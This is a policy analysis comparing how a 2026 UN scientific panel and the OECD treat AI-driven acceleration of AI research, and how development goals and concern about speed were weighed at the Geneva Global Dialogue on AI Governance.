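The UN panel's July report and the OECD paper differ most in how they explain the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They are equally weak on how anyone would notice that loop.

| Question | UN panel | OECD team |
|---|---|---|
| Do they state a mechanism? | Briefly: AI writes code, which feeds back into AI progress | Yes: coding, algorithms, faster experiments and training data, with possible bottlenecks |
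| Do they give a size? | No | Only for acceleration from all causes: each doubling 10% faster, with 3% and 30% as alternatives |
| Do they name a warning sign? | No | No |
| Do they propose a way to measure it? | No | No |

The panel's members listed seven areas, from productivity to the environment, where evidence was too thin for confident conclusions. AI research automation was not among them. One of their general proposals was to track how systems behave after release, but this would largely miss research automation, because developers can use a model for their own research before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

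Faster AI progress would be a late sign that AI is speeding up AI research. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that acceleration becomes visible only once a model already has the new capabilities. Researchers would then still have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional computing power. The United Nations report's chart of acceleration therefore cannot give early warning, and it does not identify a cause.

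Companies publish some earlier signs, but these mostly measure effort. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026, total agent effort was still lower than human effort. The change is striking, but an agent can spend a whole day on a dead end. OpenAI's figures would be more informative if the company also published how long a typical idea takes to go from proposal to tested result, and how much of that time is spent waiting for chips or for a person to check the work.

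OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, already had a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The panel's members cited the framework but did not discuss that threshold. R&D World reports that METR concluded GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the threshold or enable fully automated AI research.

The judgement was not fully independent, since METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. One way of counting the runs gave a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but METR considered none of its estimates robust. A government that relied on this threshold would depend on OpenAI's definition, OpenAI's permission to publish and a measurement that METR did not consider robust.

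The panel's members asked AI developers to give national statistical offices more data for measuring the effects of AI on jobs, wages and productivity. They could also have asked for data on the companies' own research: the hours staff spend on each stage, the computing power experiments use, and the share of finished work people have to redo. Governments could use those figures to estimate s and k roughly, and could see year-on-year changes in them before the resulting models appeared.

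## How development goals and concern about speed were weighed

The UN panel's report has two short entries on the automation of AI research, while four of its eight main findings concern unequal access to AI. That emphasis suits the UN, since most of its member states are developing countries that rely on AI built elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether the panel gave too little attention to the possibility of very fast progress. The documents show how much weight each concern received, and the meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 shows which findings the governments took up.

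### Counting the emphasis

The comparison below counts each item once, classifying it by its heading or, if the heading is unclear, by its first stated purpose. An item counts as "access" if it concerns the SDGs or who can build, use, govern or benefit from AI. It counts as "speed" if it concerns how fast AI advances, races to advance it, or oversight that cannot keep up.

| List | Items | Access | Speed | Other |
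|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's recommendations, 2024 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| UN panel's cross-cutting findings, 2026 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| UN panel's evidence gaps, 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| UN panel's proposed briefs, 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OECD's future risks, 2024 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| OECD's policy actions, 2024 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| OECD scenarios, 2026 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The Advisory Body's three access recommendations are a capacity development network, a global fund for AI and a global AI data framework. All three appear under the heading "common benefits" in the United Nations text. The other four are the scientific panel, the policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Some of these could help governments follow a fast-moving technology, and the members wrote that the dialogue would help states respond to "accelerating AI". But none is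 mainly intended to address the pace of AI, which fits the members' decision to focus on the near term.

Four of the UN panel's findings concern access to AI. The panel found that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, and that AI's inputs and outcomes are uneven across countries and languages. It also found that the AI divide (the gap between countries that can build, test and shape AI and those that cannot) is about influence as well as access, and that AI needs a supportive environment to be useful. Its one finding on speed is that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The remaining findings concern AI agents, the erosion of shared reality, and human rights.

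Two of these classifications are debatable. The finding about a handful of actors could count as market structure, and the finding on agents could count as speed because it includes the entries on AI research automation. Reclassifying both would change the result from four against one to three against two.

Counting headings can also mislead, because a short finding counts as much as a long one. The United Nations report divides the eight findings into 57 lettered entries. Of these, 26 (46%) fall under the access findings and nine (16%) under the finding on speed. Adding the nine entries on agents would double the share for speed to 32%, which is still smaller than the share for access.

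More surprisingly, the panel's list of seven evidence gaps omits the pace of capability growth, although the members had described progress only as "potentially accelerating". The list covers productivity, jobs, the malicious use of chemistry and biology, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and effects on individuals and societies. It also omits how poorer countries can best build capacity, so it is not evidence that the members preferred one of the missing subjects to the other.

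The proposed briefs show the same pattern. The members named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as topics, and suggested four sectors: space, quantum technology, law and finance. None of the seven is about AI research automation or capacity-building. The briefs that followed in the autumn, on loss of control and capacity-building, were more balanced than this plan.

The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, and none of its ten policy actions is specifically about helping poorer countries acquire computing power or expertise. Its items on inequality and concentrated power apply equally within a wealthy country. The OECD later published a paper devoted to the speed of AI progress, which neither UN body has done. The scenarios address a narrower question than the UN reports, so their score of four to nil reflects that assignment more than the level of concern for poor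 countries. Still, a development ministry would find little in the OECD's texts about what to do if progress accelerates and its country cannot test the resulting systems.

### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

The Advisory Body's count of 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives depends on which seven its members chose. They took the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a GPAI declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The United Nations gives this breakdown of the countries that had joined none:

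| UN regional group | In none of the seven initiatives | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The regional pattern is stark, but the choice of initiatives makes the top of the scale look more exclusive than necessary. One of the seven was a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries, so no other country could have joined all of them. The members also left out UN instruments, in which nearly every country takes part, such as the ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The figure therefore measures exclusion from talks outside the UN, not a lack of computing power, skilled people or AI policies.

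The 2024 figure of 118 countries is also out of date. The UN panel repeated it in 2026, through the UN's trade and development agency, as the number of countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". Days later, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for two days of talks, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Only 75 member states belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives, so at least 88 of the delegations must have come from the other 118 countries, assuming that all the delegations represented member states. Most of those 118 countries have now taken part in at least one large discussion, though two days of talks give a country little influence over how companies build AI.

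### The case for putting development first

The developing countries of the Group of 77 (2026) declared in Geneva that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a policy research organisation of developing countries, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data.

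Governments had already formally backed this view. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, both by consensus. The United States led resolution 78/265, on "seizing the opportunities" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The two leading AI powers agree on little else in this field, but each chose development as the subject of its first AI resolution at the UN. This was also an easy way to win votes, since neither text requires any country to spend money.

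The best argument for this priority is that AI's benefits depend on things that poor countries often lack. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. According to the United Nations panel, it saved thousands of patients from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Without that network, a better model would have done little for those patients. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and the others would miss years of such gains if help waited until the technology settled.

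Capacity is also useful at almost any pace of AI progress, so the case for building it depends little on forecasts. If AI stalled at today's level, a country with trained staff, reliable electricity and good data could keep finding uses for it. If progress sped up, the same country would be better able to test new systems and notice when they caused harm.

Putting development first still requires a view about the speed of AI progress, because some kinds of capacity go out of date. Suppose a ministry spends four years training people for routine programming, and AI takes over most of that work in two. The money would have been better spent on skills that last longer, but the ministry could have known that only by considering how fast AI might advance.

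### The case for putting rapid progress first

*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view from a group connected to the UN. A panel wrote it for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents with no formal power over governments. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research network, chaired the panel. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had also advised on the OECD scenarios.

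*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, treated AGI within this decade as a serious possibility. It called for a special session of the General Assembly to discuss four proposals: an observatory to track progress towards AGI, a system for certifying AGI as secure, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create an international agency. Eight months earlier, the UN's AI Advisory Body had not mentioned AGI and had judged the case for an agency unproven.

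The argument is that an unlikely disaster can deserve more urgent work than a certain delay, because countries can recover from the delay and may not recover from the disaster. A country that receives an AI tutor three years late suffers a real loss but can still catch up. If people lose control of a very capable system, the damage may be irreversible, and schools and clinics everywhere would be at risk. Treaties and agencies also take years to build, so governments would have to start before the evidence was complete.

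Some speakers in Geneva made parts of this case. Richardson (2026) reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for a path towards an AI governance agency. Richardson also reports that several leaders at the final plenary warned that top companies were moving towards recursive self-improvement, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

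This position has two weaknesses. First, its urgency depends on forecasts that experts disagree about. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-made transcript, records Bengio telling the meeting that nobody could predict the path of progress, though he saw "no sign of slowdown". Second, a convention on AGI would need the countries where companies build frontier AI, and the United States rejects the whole approach. Developing countries could spend scarce diplomatic effort on a treaty that doesn't cover the companies it was written for.

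### The case that speed and inequality are one problem

UN Secretary-General António Guterres refused to choose between development goals and concern about speed. He told the Geneva meeting that AI was advancing "at runaway speed", and that the longer governments waited, the harder it would be to undo the concentration of computing power, data and talent. In Shanghai later that month, he warned that unequal computing power and expertise could widen divides in income, opportunity and security, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise describes the widening technological gap as a risk for middle powers as well as developing countries.

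Countries start from very unequal positions. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

Faster progress could widen such a gap even if a country stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose the country always uses AI that is L months behind the frontier, and the time horizon at the frontier doubles every d months. The best systems then have a time horizon 2^(L/d) times as long as that of the systems the country uses. With a lag of 12 months, the ratio is about 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months, and 8 if it is four months.

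The lag could also grow. The panel's members wrote that access to frontier models is becoming more important for producing the next generation of models. If AI takes over more of AI research, the companies that already have the best systems gain the most, and everyone else falls further behind. This is the strongest link between development goals and the concern about speed, but the members' entries on AI research automation do not mention it and instead discuss faster progress and loss of control.

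The same formula also suggests that faster progress can help poor countries even as it widens the relative gap. With a constant lag, the country's own systems improve as fast as those at the frontier. A clinic may care much more about whether its software can now read a scan than about how much better the newest model is. Guterres relied on this possibility when he said that AI could "compress decades of development into years".

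The evidence on actual use is weaker than the confident language suggests. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Dialogue that AI diffusion was 27% in the global North and 15% in the global South, and that the gap was growing. Richardson's notes give these figures for only one date, so they can't show whether the gap was growing, and Microsoft sells the products whose spread Smith wanted to encourage. Even if the gap was growing, faster capability growth may not have caused it, because electricity, internet access and income also affect who uses AI.

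### Where the three views part

The most obvious conflict is over money, but the sums are so unequal that safety work is hardly the reason development lacks funds. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Cancelling every UN discussion of AGI would free very little money for laboratories in Africa.

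A prominent place in a UN report has also not been enough to secure money, and governments have found it easier to create bodies that advise and discuss than one that provides money. The Advisory Body's members recommended both a scientific panel and a global fund in September 2024. By July 2026 the panel had published its first report, while Guterres was still promising to submit recommendations for the fund. The capacity network was a little further along than the fund, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for it.

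Attention is more limited than one might infer from the financial figures. The UN panel produces one report a year and the Dialogue lasts two days, so time spent on child safety or crop forecasts is not available for AI research automation. The Carnegie proposal for two separate reports would have reduced this competition, but governments chose a single panel with a broad subject.

The claim that speed and inequality are one problem holds up well where the same work addresses both. To narrow the AI divide, the panel's members suggested national and regional AI safety institutes and temporary postings of technical experts to regulators. A team in Nairobi that can test a model in Swahili could check whether it gives bad medical advice and whether a new release has dangerous abilities.

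Development goals are much harder to reconcile with rules that limit access. Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt the system to local needs without fear that a foreign company will switch it off, but they also let criminals remove the safeguards. A strict rule against releasing dangerous models with open weights would protect people everywhere, but countries that cannot train their own models would lose the most.

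How much people lose by waiting depends on how fast AI advances. If a safety rule delayed access by six months, the formula above gives a ratio of 1.8 at a doubling time of seven months and 2.8 at four months. Faster progress strengthens the case for checking a model before release, but it also means that those waiting lose more with each month of checking. Guterres asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also asked for "locked-in access" for developing countries. He did not explain which should take priority if a model failed the baseline.

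Blocking global safety rules would not guarantee access either. The panel's members expect national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models anyway. In April 2026, developers limited some models with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations. Tanner and colleagues also report that many countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance about access after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A developing country might do better under shared rules that include a right to appeal than under decisions made by the US government or a company.

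The views also rest on different assumptions about who would suffer from fast change. For misuse, the evidence points to poorer countries. The United Nations panel wrote that these countries are less able to limit the damage, and that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A safeguard designed to catch English-language bank fraud may miss a scam in a local language on an East African mobile payment service. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

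The panel cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that found jobs in emerging and developing economies less exposed to AI than those in rich ones. In Latin America, exposure is concentrated among educated city workers with formal jobs. A sudden rise in AI's abilities could therefore disrupt work in Paris before work in rural Senegal. However, most of the research comes from advanced economies, and the panel warns that it may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. A severe loss of control over AI could harm people in every country, including those whose governments had no say in the decisions that led to it.

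Whether to put development or safety first is too broad a question for a government to answer, because policies affect the two goals differently. Local testing helps with both, while limits on open-weight models require a trade-off between them. To decide on such limits, a government has to judge how dangerous the next models will be, and it needs evidence about how fast capabilities could advance. This is a good reason for a panel focused on development to cover speed more fully.

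### What governments did with the findings in Geneva

The General Assembly had tied the Dialogue to development from the beginning. The Dialogue's stated purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, includes helping AI contribute to the SDGs and "closing the digital divides between and within countries". The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. "Safety" covers far more than rapid progress, including child protection and the reliability of ordinary products, so the ranking does not show that these groups were worried about AGI.

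Bengio and Ressa presented the report on the first morning. Guterres had already summed it up for the delegates as three warnings, about speed, power and truth. To support the warning about speed, he said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, which measures adoption. He also said that systems were acting with less and less human oversight, but did not mention that the time horizon was doubling every four to seven months. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, came closer to discussing the automation of AI research when she noted that developers were building AI into software development.

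The Group of 77 used the report most directly. It presented the findings as scientific confirmation of concerns developing countries had long raised, that capabilities, computing power, data and expertise are concentrated and that without investment AI could deepen existing inequalities. This account is accurate but covers only half the report, omitting the panel's finding on speed and its warnings about agents. The bloc asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN.

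China, which is associated with that statement, also spoke separately. Ambassador Jia Guide called for a focus on capacity-building with the UN as the main channel, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, a definition that suits China because its companies offer an alternative to American models. The ministry's short summary contains nothing about the pace of progress or the panel's findings.

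Of the four, the European Union emphasized speed the most. Its representative, Roberto Viola, said that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago", according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. He warned of a race to the bottom and argued that the panel's independence was essential because the political debate was outpacing the evidence. He added that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need for timely information-sharing and preparation across borders. He came closest of the four to basing a practical demand on the pace of AI, but he cited none of the panel's measurements and proposed no threshold for action.

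The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland of the White House's science and technology office. According to Richardson, she said that widespread, responsible adoption would bring large benefits and that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Neither Richardson's account nor the one by Tanner and colleagues records any response to the panel's findings. The low-level delegation matched earlier US policy. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had dismissed global governance of AI outright in February. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that by June a State Department official saw some value in coordination on actual harms.

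Individual governments were sometimes blunter than the blocs. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said AI would develop rapidly, "perhaps faster than any of us realize", and that international cooperation had to match its speed. Germany belongs to the OECD and has far more technical staff than most UN members, so it can more easily attend to the next generation of systems as well as access to the current one.

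The two co-chairs of the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, then had to condense all this. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- lasting divides in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
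- human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

None of the four areas of convergence covers the pace of progress, AI research automation or loss of control. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the Dialogue's four themes, but it did not become an area of convergence. This is partly because a list of points on which 163 delegations were converging leaves out anything that a few of them dispute or that most did not raise. The list is therefore a poor guide to what the panel had found, though a fair one to what governments could agree on in July 2026.

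### The autumn after Geneva

The General Assembly's recorded follow-up that autumn was organisational. On 16 October its president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea to chair the next Dialogue, according to the United Nations. It will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for the SDGs. The panel's next annual report is due to inform the Dialogue, so governments should receive new evidence about ten months after the first report. Pairing the Dialogue with this forum will probably draw more development officials than frontier AI specialists.

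At a discussion in late July that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. But several thought the panel had widened the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

Meanwhile, both powers were offering access on their own terms. In July, 29 countries, few of them African, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica had reached 24 signatories in June, including El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations that created the Dialogue. The UN's fund is still a proposal, so countries have reason to look to these partnerships if they want computing power soon.

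The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Participants in the July discussion pointed out that its current mandate covers only one more meeting. The panel's members serve until 2029, so unless governments renew the mandate, the panel could still be reporting on how fast AI is advancing after the forum governments created to discuss its findings has closed.
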